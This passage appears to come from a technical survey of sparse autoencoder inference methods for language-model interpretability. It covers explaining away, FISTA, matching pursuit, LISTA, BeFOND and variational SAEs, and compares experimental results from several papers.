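When activations contain noise, no method can recover every code exactly, so the natural target is the posterior. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues proved a second limit, for on-off latents with independent priors and Gaussian noise. If a latent's atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of the form f(w·x + b) equals the latent's posterior probability for every activation x. This holds for any scalar function f, so changing the nonlinearity cannot remove the limit.

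The reason is explaining away. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Each factor is on with probability 0.1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The table compares two activations.

| Activation | Projection on atom 1 | Projection on atom 2 | Probability of factor 1 | Probability of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1, or (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
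| 0.8 times atom 2, or (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Both activations have the same projection on atom 2, so an encoder that uses atom 2 as its row for the second latent must give that latent the same value in both cases. But factor 2 is more than five times as probable for the second activation, because factor 1 already accounts for the projection in the first.

A different row can separate these two activations, but it will fail to separate others. Using the difference between the atoms, (−0.2, 0.6), as the row gives −0.20 for the first activation and 0.16 for the second. But it also gives 0.16 for the weak activation (0, 0.27), where the probability of factor 2 is only 0.004.

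The general proof looks at how the posterior changes with x. Let aᵢ = 10dᵢ·x − 7.2, which is the log-odds of factor i if we know that the other factor is off. The log-odds of factor 2 are then

a₂ + log[(1 + e^(a₁ − 8)) / (1 + e^(a₁))],

where 8 is the overlap divided by the noise variance. If factor 1 is clearly absent, a₁ is very negative, the correction vanishes, and the log-odds rise fastest along d₂. If a₁ is well inside the range from 0 to 8, the correction is close to −a₁ and the log-odds rise fastest along d₂ − d₁, which is 72 degrees away. A function of one projection always changes fastest along the same line, so it cannot do both.

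If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and no two atoms are parallel, the theorem applies to all but at most n − 1 latents, where n is the number of dimensions. With 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, it applies to at least 61,441. The theorem covers encoders with ReLU or JumpReLU, Gated autoencoders that use shared weights to select latents and set their strength, and BatchTopK once its threshold is fixed.

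The theorem does not cover Top-K, because whether Top-K keeps a latent depends on the raw values of all the others. In the example, with the atoms as encoder rows, Top-K with K = 1 keeps the right latent for both activations, but with K = 2 it keeps both latents each time. Competition between latents therefore helps only if K is close to the number of active factors, and even then it does not produce the posterior.

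Like the rank theorem, this theorem does not bound the error, but Vafaii and colleagues calculated the error for a numerical version of the rain-and-sprinkler example, in which a wet roof points to rain. They numerically fitted the best possible single-projection encoder, and its average KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.0216 nats, compared with 0.0085 for the best mean-field approximation. When the lawn is fairly wet, changing the roof from ambiguous to clearly wet reduces the exact probability of the sprinkler from 0.29 to 0.03. The mean-field value falls from 0.23 to 0.02. The encoder's value also falls, but too little, from 0.14 to 0.06.

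### FISTA and matching pursuit

Per-input methods let each latent respond to what the others have already explained. The fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA) solves the sparse coding problem with an L1 penalty. Its simpler predecessor, ISTA, starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← shrink(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L, λ/2L).

The difference x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code does not explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each atom matches that part. The constant L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD and keeps the steps small enough to be stable. The shrink function moves every entry towards zero by λ/(2L), stopping at zero. FISTA adds momentum by starting each step from a point further along the direction of the previous change. After t steps, the upper bound on its error in the objective falls as 1/t² instead of 1/t.

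ISTA's first step from zero multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a threshold, as an SAE encoder does. Explaining away begins at the second step. For the activation (1, 0) with λ = 0.2, the second latent's strength is 0.39 after one step, 0.34 after two and 0.30 after three, and the final code is (0.9, 0). When the activation is 0.8 times atom 2, the final code is (0, 0.7). Both codes select the right factor, though the L1 penalty shrinks its strength, as usual.

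Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time:

1. Set the residual equal to the activation.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, in absolute value.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's latent, and subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has enough active latents or the residual is small.

It solves both activations in the example exactly, in one round each. Orthogonal matching pursuit also uses least squares to refit the strengths of all the chosen atoms after each round.

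Both versions are greedy, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong result. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the activation is the sum of the first two. The first two atoms each have a dot product of 1 with the activation, but the third has 1.2, so the algorithm first chooses the only atom that isn't in the sum. The orthogonal version can correct this if it is allowed three atoms, because refitting then gives the wrong atom a strength of zero, but it fails if it is limited to two.

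One can use these algorithms with a dictionary that an SAE has already learned, which is called inference-time optimisation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two forms, in which FISTA starts either from zero or from the encoder's output. They also describe replacing the encoder throughout training by alternating between finding codes for a fixed dictionary and updating the dictionary for fixed codes.

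Per-input inference may also handle changes in the data better than an encoder does. Suppose factor 1 appears only with factor 2 during training. An encoder can lower its loss by treating evidence for factor 2 as evidence for factor 1, but this shortcut fails on an input where factor 1 appears with factor 3 instead. FISTA with a fixed dictionary has no encoder that could learn the shortcut, although the dictionary may still reflect which factors occurred together.

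### Encoders with more than one step

An encoder can take several steps and still be amortised. Learned ISTA (LISTA), which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network. Each layer computes

z ← shrink(Sz + Wx, θ).

Setting W = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/2L would reproduce ISTA exactly. LISTA instead learns W, S and θ, so that a few steps get close to what ISTA would reach after many. When two atoms have a positive overlap, their entry in ISTA's S is negative, so activating one latent lowers the other's raw value.

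As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, LISTA treats the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together. The iterative encoder in Nelson and colleagues' identifiable autoencoder has the same structure as LISTA, but their model also learns the dictionary. The main obstacle to using either encoder with a large dictionary is the size of S. With 65,536 latents, S has 4.3 billion entries, 16 times as many as an SAE encoder for 4,096-dimensional activations.

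An encoder can be made deeper without imitating any algorithm. O'Neill and colleagues put a hidden layer between the activation and the code and kept the linear decoder. The raw values are then no longer linear in the code, so step 4 of the rank argument fails. The hidden layer could in principle learn to compare rival explanations, but the architecture doesn't force it to. Their encoder for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations had 8,448 hidden units and 16,896 latents, so it needs about 149 million multiplications per activation, compared with 13 million for a one-layer encoder.

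*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) changes the encoder for a different reason, to capture concepts that no linear boundary can separate. Its encoder, SpaDE, found some of these concepts that other SAEs missed.

A much cheaper correction comes from a reader's comment on *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. After one ordinary pass, it calculates for each active latent

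dᵢ·(x − x̂) + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²,

which is the projection on its atom of everything that the other latents leave unexplained. If the score is below a threshold, the method sets the latent to zero. For the activation (1, 0), an encoder with atoms as rows returns (1, 0.8). The scores are 0.36 and 0, so the second latent goes and the remaining code is exact. The same correction also works for 0.8 times atom 2. But it can only remove latents. If both factors are on with strength 1, the encoder returns 1.8 for each, and the correction keeps both values. Claude agents found the method, and the commenter had not yet tested it on SAEBench, a benchmark for language-model autoencoders.

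### Variational updates in BeFOND

FISTA and matching pursuit return one code. BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, instead estimates a probability rᵢ that each latent is on. It assumes on-off latents, so the length of an atom sets the strength of its factor. The approximate posterior is mean-field, and the method updates the log-odds uᵢ of every latent at once. If the noise has the same variance σ² in each coordinate, the rate of change of uᵢ is

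dᵢ·x/σ² − ‖dᵢ‖²/2σ² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ/σ²)rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰).

Each term has a simple meaning:

- dᵢ·x/σ² is the direct evidence for the latent, which an ordinary encoder could also compute.
- ‖dᵢ‖²/2σ² offsets the advantage that a long atom would otherwise have, since its dot products tend to be large.
- The sum removes the evidence that other latents already explain, in proportion to their overlap and their current probabilities.
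- β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰) pulls the log-odds back towards their prior value uᵢ⁰. With β = 1, the objective is the ordinary ELBO.

For the activation (1, 0), the evidence for factor 2 is 8, the length term subtracts 5, the prior log-odds are −2.2, and the sum subtracts 8r₁. If both probabilities start at 0.10 and each update moves a third of the way to its target, the probability of factor 2 goes from 0.10 to 0.19, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. It rises at first because of its own evidence, then falls as factor 1 becomes more probable. It settles at 0.001, well below the exact 0.11. For 0.8 times atom 2, the probability of factor 2 settles at 0.69, compared with the exact 0.61. BeFOND therefore distinguishes the two activations, but it is overconfident, like any mean-field method.

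Ordinary gradient ascent on the ELBO would multiply the whole expression by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ). A latent with a probability of 0.001 would then hardly respond to new evidence. BeFOND removes this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the parameters.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough of these updates give a lower average KL divergence from the posterior than any single-projection encoder can. For an overcomplete dictionary with atoms of equal length, the conditions require the atoms to be shorter than two standard deviations of the noise. This restriction is severe because, with a prior of 0.1, an activation exactly equal to such an atom would give its factor a probability below one half, even with no competing factor. With longer atoms, the mean-field objective can have several local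 optima, one for each rival explanation. The result therefore doesn't apply to the two-factor example, where the atoms are 3.2 standard deviations long.

The practical version of BeFOND also departs from ordinary Bayesian inference by counting the same evidence repeatedly. After each round of updates, it uses the current probabilities as the new prior and processes the same activation again. If each round were exact and β were 1, ten rounds would raise the probability of factor 2 for the second activation from 0.61 to almost 1. The output is therefore closer to the single best on-off explanation than to a measure of uncertainty.

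### Learning the dictionary with natural gradients

BeFOND uses the same principle to update the dictionary:

rate of change of D = η(⟨xrᵀ⟩ − DE)Eₚ⁻¹.

Angle brackets denote an average over the batch, and η is the learning rate. The matrix ⟨xrᵀ⟩ measures how activations vary with the inferred latents. E contains the average probabilities that each latent is on and that both latents in each pair are on, so DE is the current dictionary's prediction of ⟨xrᵀ⟩. Eₚ contains the corresponding probabilities under the prior. No gradient passes through the inference steps, so they don't have to be kept in memory.

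Multiplying by Eₚ⁻¹ compensates for some factors being rarer than others. For an isolated factor, the average gradient is proportional to how often the factor occurs, so ordinary gradient descent corrects a factor present in 0.1% of activations a hundredth as fast as one present in 10%. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if E and Eₚ are equal, the natural gradient corrects every error in the dictionary at the same rate.

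The advantage is smaller when the alternative is Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, because Adam already rescales its steps. If the frequency of the ith most common factor is proportional to 1/i and there are 65,536 factors, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 65,536 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. In a simplified analysis of Adam, it takes at least 256 times as long. BeFOND's compensation is only approximate because E and Eₚ are not equal in practice. It also assumes the inferred latents are right, which is hardest to ensure for rare factors early in training.

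### Cost

The table gives a rough count of multiplications for 65,536 latents and 4,096-dimensional activations. One unit is the number of multiplications an SAE encoder needs per activation, about 268 million.

| Method | Assumed settings | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | One pass | 1 |
| Deeper encoder | One hidden layer of 32,768 units | 8.5 |
| BeFOND | 10 steps | 20 |
| Matching pursuit | 50 active latents | 50 |
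| LISTA | 5 steps with a full matrix S | 65 |
| FISTA | 100 steps | 200 |

The settings matter as much as the methods. Five steps of FISTA would take less computation than five of LISTA, because FISTA computes the interactions from the dictionary instead of storing them in a matrix S. Skipping the zeros in its code could nearly halve FISTA's computation again.

Training also requires computation to update the dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues timed the first million tokens of training on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND took 989 seconds and BatchTopK took 70. At those rates, their full run of 50 million tokens would take almost 14 hours with BeFOND and about one hour with BatchTopK. A slower method could make up some of this time if it needed fewer tokens.

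*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that amortisation is most attractive for large datasets and highly overcomplete dictionaries. But for a given number of dimensions, a wider dictionary also has more overlap between atoms, so explaining away matters most in the same cases where the encoder saves the most computation.

Different tasks can use different methods. Searching billions of tokens for examples of a latent requires a fast encoder. When an analysis depends on a thousand activations, it is practical to run FISTA on each, which takes about as much compute in total as 200,000 encoder passes. FISTA can improve the codes, but it cannot correct wrong directions in the learned dictionary.

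### Whether the network uses what a strong encoder finds

Saving compute is one reason to use a simple encoder. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for simple encoders to another, a concern in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) that a more powerful method might extract features the transformer itself does not use. An attention head or a multilayer perceptron begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so if detecting a factor takes a hundred optimisation steps, the next layer may be unable to detect it.

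O'Neill and colleagues reply that this restriction is too strict. They see no reason why one linear layer should be enough to decode activations produced by many rounds of attention and nonlinear processing. They add that researchers can use a stronger encoder while keeping the decoder linear, so they can still steer the model by adding or removing atoms. They also found that their deeper encoder's latents were easier to interpret than those of an ordinary SAE.

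The concern is how later layers use the activations, and knowing that a complex process produced them does not resolve it. Interpretability does not resolve it either, because a latent may track a property that the network does not use. A simple encoder can have the same problem, though, and a network with many layers still to run could itself carry out several steps of explaining away.

In the two-factor example, the probability that factor 2 helped produce the activation (1, 0) is only 0.11. But if the next layer measures factor 2 by projecting the activation onto atom 2, it gets 0.8, the same value it would get from an activation of 0.8 times atom 2. The network would then behave as though factor 2 were partly present. A per-input method would better explain what produced the activation, while a single projection would better predict what the next layer does with it.

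## Experiments on whether better inference recovers better factors

A better inference method could find better codes with an existing dictionary. It could also lead to a better dictionary if it replaces the encoder during training. Three papers test both possibilities, on synthetic data with known factors and on language models. Their conclusions differ on whether the encoder or the dictionary is the main obstacle. David Klindt is a co-author of all three, so the papers are not fully independent.

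### Sixteen factors in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated activations with eight coordinates from 16 factors, three of which were active at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, sparse coding with its own learned dictionary, and inference-time optimisation with the SAE's dictionary. The experiment had three versions, which differed in what the methods were given.

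In one version, the encoders trained directly on the true codes. The deeper encoder reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 factors in 200 dimensions. In another version, the methods had the true dictionary but not the codes. The deeper encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and inference-time optimisation did best. One-layer encoders can therefore make sizeable errors even with a perfect dictionary, which the impossibility theorems alone could not show.

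In the most realistic version, the methods were given neither the codes nor the dictionary. Sparse coding produced codes with an MCC more than 10% higher than any other method's. Sparse coding and the deeper encoder both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. Inference-time optimisation had been the best method when given the correct dictionary, but with the SAE's dictionary it scored about the same as the SAE.

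Sparse coding had a smaller advantage when some factors were much more common and stronger than others, as they probably are in language models. The MCC of the codes also fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 for all methods. But O'Neill and colleagues used a basic form of sparse coding. When they tried least angle regression, a classical algorithm for problems with an L1 penalty, it recovered both the codes and the dictionary substantially better. Their SAEs were also basic, and they did not test Top-K or JumpReLU.

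### Interpretability on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens of activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The methods were the ordinary SAE, the deeper encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm, a per-input method in which active latents suppress others that overlap with them.

Nobody knows the true factors of GPT-2, so the experiment on it measured interpretability instead. For 500 random latents per method, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the tokens that activated the latent most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the per-input method. A score of 0.6 is poor, because answering "yes" every time would give 0.67 with equal numbers of activating and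 non-activating examples.

| Method | Median F1 | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Latents that never activate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | about 0.6 | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| Deeper encoder | 0.83 | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Per-input method | about 0.6 | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% |

The result for the per-input method is weak evidence against per-input inference. All three methods used the same learning rate and L1 penalty, but settings that suit an encoder may not suit an algorithm that takes 100 gradient steps per batch. The per-input method never set a latent exactly to zero, so its count of 18.6 active latents depends on ignoring values below 0.00001. It also used about half as many latents as the SAE, so the two were not compared at equal sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training explains its low score.

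The deeper encoder's advantage is harder to dismiss, because the encoder reconstructed its inputs better than the SAE did while using fewer latents. But the test used only each latent's strongest activations.

### New combinations of familiar factors

O'Neill and colleagues drew their training and test data from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead tested methods on combinations of factors that never occurred in training.

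A small example shows why new combinations are difficult. Take the three directions from the rank argument, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let active factors have strengths between 0 and 1. The training data include factors one and two together, and factors two and three together, but never one and three. A linear probe has to decide whether z₁ is above 0.5. The best probe computes

x₁ + 0.58x₂ = z₁ − z₃

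and compares the result with 0.5. This works perfectly in training, because z₃ is zero whenever factor one is active. When factors one and three occur together, however, the probe detects factor one only if z₁ exceeds 0.5 + z₃. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, its accuracy falls to 62.5%. Sparse coding with the true dictionary would make no errors, because each activation has only one code with at most two active factors.

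The main experiments used between 50 and 10,000 factors. The first factor occurred only with factors from one half of the list in training, and only with factors from the other half in the test. A classifier used each method's codes to predict whether the first factor's strength was above 0.5. As an upper limit on performance, Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true dictionary. Using these codes, the classifier was about 97% accurate on new combinations even with 10,000 factors, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task.

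DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. With up to 500 factors, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With 10,000 factors, its MCC fell to about 0.3. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

More training data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 factors in 47 dimensions, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 raised DL-FISTA's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders levelled off at 0.35–0.45, even with 100,000 examples. JumpReLU's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

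A stronger encoder also failed on new combinations of factors. In a three-factor example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered the latents almost perfectly for pairs of factors seen in training, but it assigned activations from the new pair to those familiar pairs. The benefits of a deeper encoder in O'Neill and colleagues' tests may therefore not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

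### Swapping the encoder for FISTA

To find the source of the SAEs' errors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The MCC stayed at roughly 0.15–0.4, compared with 0.75–0.95 for DL-FISTA with its own dictionary. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 steps. The SAEs' atoms had about the right length but often pointed in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is dictionary learning, not inference.

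The more detailed results complicate this conclusion. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders were barely sparse. In the smaller experiments they activated about 90% of their latents, so only about one active latent in ten corresponded to an active factor. When an autoencoder can use nearly all its latents, training puts little pressure on it to learn the directions that give sparse codes. The sparsity penalty in SAE training had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. A stronger penalty might have produced better dictionaries with the same type of encoder.

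The Top-K autoencoder, which has a fixed number of active latents, gave a different result, and its main problem seems to have been the encoder. With 100 factors, the average cosine similarity between its atoms and the true directions was 0.93, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. In the experiment on training-set size, which also used 100 factors, the encoder's own codes never exceeded an MCC of about 0.45, even on familiar combinations, and only about half the latents it activated were correct.

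The result of the swap also depended on the choice of penalty. With 5,000 factors, the best setting for FISTA raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders. The true dictionary gave about 0.95, so better inference closed roughly a fifth of the gap for those autoencoders.

Every method failed to learn large dictionaries, which may partly reflect a lack of data. The experiments on scale used 5,000 training examples with ten active factors each, so each factor was active in about ten examples when there were 5,000 factors, and in about five when there were 10,000. In the experiment with 100 factors, DL-FISTA scored 0.5 when each factor appeared about ten times and 0.98 when each appeared about a hundred times. If factors in larger dictionaries also need about a hundred appearances each, learning 5,000 factors would take about 50,000 examples. The poor results at scale are therefore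 weak evidence that dictionary learning fails with large dictionaries in general.

### Small gains in classifying text

In their language model experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use the codes to label text in eight datasets on topics such as news categories and product reviews.

| Method | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |
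| Top-K SAE on Gemma, SAE on Pythia | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six of them, but by less than 0.2 points on average. On Pythia, its lead of 0.17 points was about as large as the variation between runs of the raw-activation probe.

The results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 latents, but they provide little evidence about whether it recovers the right factors. The classifier could combine many latents, so a method could do well without giving any concept its own latent. The test also did not withhold combinations of concepts, so it could not reveal the failure seen in the synthetic experiments.

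### BeFOND on synthetic data

Vafaii and colleagues changed both inference and dictionary learning in BeFOND. They tested it on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of artificial activations, with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions and one latent per factor. The table also gives the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of factors. "Revised" means Vafaii and colleagues changed the training recipe, mainly to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

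| Method | Inference | MCC | F1 for rare factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | One pass | 0.483 | 0.187 |
| BatchTopK | One pass | 0.536 | 0.298 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | One pass | 0.583 | 0.405 |
| ReLU with L1 | One pass | 0.651 | 0.524 |
| Mean-field with Adam | Iterative | 0.784 | 0.726 |
| Matching pursuit | Iterative | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK, revised | One pass | 0.812 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK, revised | One pass | 0.841 | 0.846 |
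| JumpReLU, revised | One pass | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| BeFOND | Iterative | 0.898 | 0.952 |

Matryoshka autoencoders also train smaller sections of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

With the original training recipes, all three iterative methods beat all the one-pass methods. But about half of JumpReLU's latents were inactive, and the revised recipe raised its MCC from 0.483 to 0.861 while keeping a one-pass encoder. It then beat matching pursuit and the mean-field method. Much of the apparent advantage of iterative inference therefore came from training the one-pass methods poorly. BeFOND still did best, and its lead was larger for rare factors. The revised recipes had only one run each.

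Iterative inference helped more when factors overlapped heavily. In another test, Vafaii and colleagues used 4,096 latents and packed the same number of factors into fewer dimensions. Going from 768 dimensions to 384 reduced BatchTopK's MCC from 0.725 to 0.624, but BeFOND's only from 0.812 to 0.799. At 256 dimensions, BatchTopK fell to 0.488 and JumpReLU to 0.559, while matching pursuit still scored 0.682. But the mean-field method, which is also iterative, fell to 0.470.

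Vafaii and colleagues also removed the interactions that let BeFOND's latents suppress their rivals (explaining away), while keeping the learning rate and other settings the same. At 256 dimensions, the learned dictionary's MCC was 0.281 without these interactions and 0.686 with them. This is direct evidence that better inference during training can produce better atoms, but the gap may overstate how much worse an SAE's dictionary would be. An SAE's encoder has its own weights and can partly adapt to overlap between atoms, whereas BeFOND without interactions can only compare the activation with each atom separately.

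The learning rule mattered too. BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.5 after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradients were still below 0.5 after 100,000. However, the mean-field method, which learned its dictionary with Adam, eventually reached 0.784.

### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues used two tests from SAEBench on language models. Sparse probing measures how accurately one or a few latents can predict a labelled concept, across 113 tasks. RAVEL measures whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Its overall score is the average of a cause score, for changing the target attribute, and an isolation score, for leaving the others unchanged.

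They trained BeFOND and the baselines on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 and chose the baselines' sparsity to maximise their scores. They also evaluated the public Gemma Scope autoencoders. The table gives the results with 524,288 latents.

| Method | Training tokens | RAVEL | Cause | Isolation | One-latent accuracy | Five-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
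| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.748 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.811 |

The improvement on RAVEL is substantial. BeFOND's edits were more effective and had fewer side effects, and it led at every dictionary width. The improvement in concept detection is much smaller. It is 1.5 percentage points when the classifier uses one latent, and it almost disappears when the classifier can use five. In smaller dictionaries, BeFOND had no clear advantage over the best Gemma Scope autoencoders. With about 16,000 latents, one-latent accuracy was 0.771 for BeFOND and 0.773 for Gemma Scope, and with about 65,000 it was 0.776 for BeFOND and 0.779 for Gemma Scope.

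Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's one-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's training data. Much of this reduction is not specific to BeFOND, since the two BatchTopK variants also matched Gemma Scope's accuracy with 50 million tokens, 160 times fewer than Gemma Scope used.

BeFOND is much slower per token, so BatchTopK could have trained on about 700 million tokens in the same time. Gemma Scope scored 0.756 on RAVEL after training on 8 billion tokens, which suggests that more data alone would not have closed the gap, although Gemma Scope also differs in architecture and preprocessing.

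The mean-field baseline is also iterative, with 20 steps to BeFOND's ten, but it scored below every one-pass method in the table, so iterative inference is not enough by itself. The baseline learned its dictionary with Adam, so BeFOND's natural-gradient learning rule could explain part of the difference. But the two methods also used different inference updates and training settings, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

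### Matching pursuit on language models

Other per-input methods have had mixed results on language models, according to Vafaii and colleagues' review of earlier work. In December 2025, David Chanin, a co-author of the BeFOND paper, reported that autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed activations better than the one-pass methods he tested, but did worse at sparse probing and took much longer to train. He recommended against them as a first choice for practical interpretability work. By contrast, their results on SynthSAEBench were strong.

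One possible reason is that matching pursuit assigns too high a strength to the first latent it selects. Suppose two factors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are active with strengths 1 and 0.8. Matching pursuit selects the first factor and assigns it a strength of 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.48. The second factor gets only 0.51. The two latents still reconstruct most of the activation, but each one's strength depends on which other factor is active.

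Vafaii and colleagues also cite *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* by Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), which found that refining the codes of a trained BatchTopK autoencoder improved its reconstruction but hardly changed its probing scores. However, per-input inference generally improved intervention results on Pythia 160M. BeFOND's gains were also larger in interventions than in detection.

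### Separating inference errors from dictionary errors

The swap test assumes that one can judge a dictionary separately from the encoder that helped train it. The test is a reasonable way to find out whether a finished dictionary is usable, but it does not identify what went wrong in training, because wrong codes can cause the dictionary to learn wrong atoms.

For example, take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with no noise. Suppose that an encoder always gets the first factor's strength right but adds half of it to the second latent. The dictionary that best fits these codes has the correct second atom, but its first atom is

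(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, −0.4),

which is 30 degrees from the true direction. Reconstruction is perfect, because the error in the atom cancels the error in the code. Now replace the encoder with FISTA, using a very small penalty. If only factor one is active, the activation is (1, 0), and the only exact code with this dictionary has both latents active. FISTA therefore makes the same mistake as the encoder. The swap test would blame the dictionary, even though the encoder caused the error.

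An encoder could learn to avoid this mistake with two factors in two dimensions, but a one-layer encoder cannot get every code right when there are more factors than dimensions, so some distortion of the dictionary is likely. Two experiments support this explanation. O'Neill and colleagues obtained a better dictionary by adding a hidden layer to the encoder, and Vafaii and colleagues did so by restoring the interactions between latents. The distortion can be modest, however, since a one-pass method using the revised JumpReLU recipe reached an MCC of 0.861 once more of its latents stayed active.

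The disagreement between the papers is therefore partly about what "bottleneck" means. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that better inference usually cannot make up for a bad dictionary, while O'Neill and colleagues show that better inference still improves the codes when the dictionary is perfect. These results can both be true, and neither rules out the encoder as a cause of the bad dictionary. No single percentage can divide the total error between the encoder and the dictionary, because the benefit of improving one depends on how good the other is.

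A useful experiment would be to train a dictionary with BeFOND, freeze it, and fit a one-pass encoder to it. If the RAVEL score stayed near 0.83, iterative inference would be needed only during training, and researchers could analyse billions of tokens with the fast encoder. If the score fell to about 0.75, they would need the slower method for analysis too. Vafaii and colleagues' tests with different numbers of inference steps suggest that whether the fast encoder is good enough may depend on the task. With the dictionary fixed, concept detection was best after the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps.

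## Training with a sampled posterior on activations

Most of the methods compared so far return a single code for each activation. BeFOND returns probabilities, but it computes them without drawing samples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains on random samples from its approximate posterior, which could in principle let it learn how uncertain each latent is. The simplest way to do this with activations is to add Gaussian noise to a Top-K autoencoder, but this has worked badly, largely because the noise disrupts the selection of latents. Other designs model a latent's presence separately from its strength, but researchers have rarely tested them on language models.

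### The variational sparse autoencoder

A variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) makes three changes to an ordinary SAE. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single value. Training then samples the latent's value with the reparameterisation trick, z = μ + sε. Finally, the loss includes the KL divergence between each latent's Gaussian and a standard normal prior, with weight β:

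‖x − x̂‖² + β Σᵢ ½(sᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − log sᵢ²).

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, hoped that sampling noise would organise the latents better. Sampling turns each latent from a point into a blurred region, so they expected unrelated latents to move apart so that they overlapped less, and similar ones to group together. But Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in a LessWrong post that the KL term did not make the codes sparse, so they added a Top-K step after the sampling. A draw from a Gaussian is almost never exactly zero, and a squared penalty shrinks the means without setting any to zero.

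Applying a ReLU after sampling does not solve this. In *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026), the share of zeros in a Gaussian VAE with a ReLU stayed at about 50% for every KL weight of 1 or more. This is the share expected if the latents match the prior, since half of all draws from a standard normal are negative. With a Poisson posterior, whose samples are counts, the share of zeros rose steadily with the KL weight.

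The 2025 version of Baker and Li's paper found that the vSAE reconstructed slightly worse than a standard Top-K autoencoder and had many more dead latents (latents that never activate). It attributed both problems to the KL term. A November 2026 revision has new experiments, with 13 random seeds for most of the main comparisons, and gives a different explanation.

### A variational autoencoder that does not sample

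The 2025 version fixed every standard deviation at 1, so the KL term for a latent is ½μ². The revision adds that nothing is sampled in this configuration, which the released code uses. The model is therefore a Top-K autoencoder with an L2 penalty on its latents.

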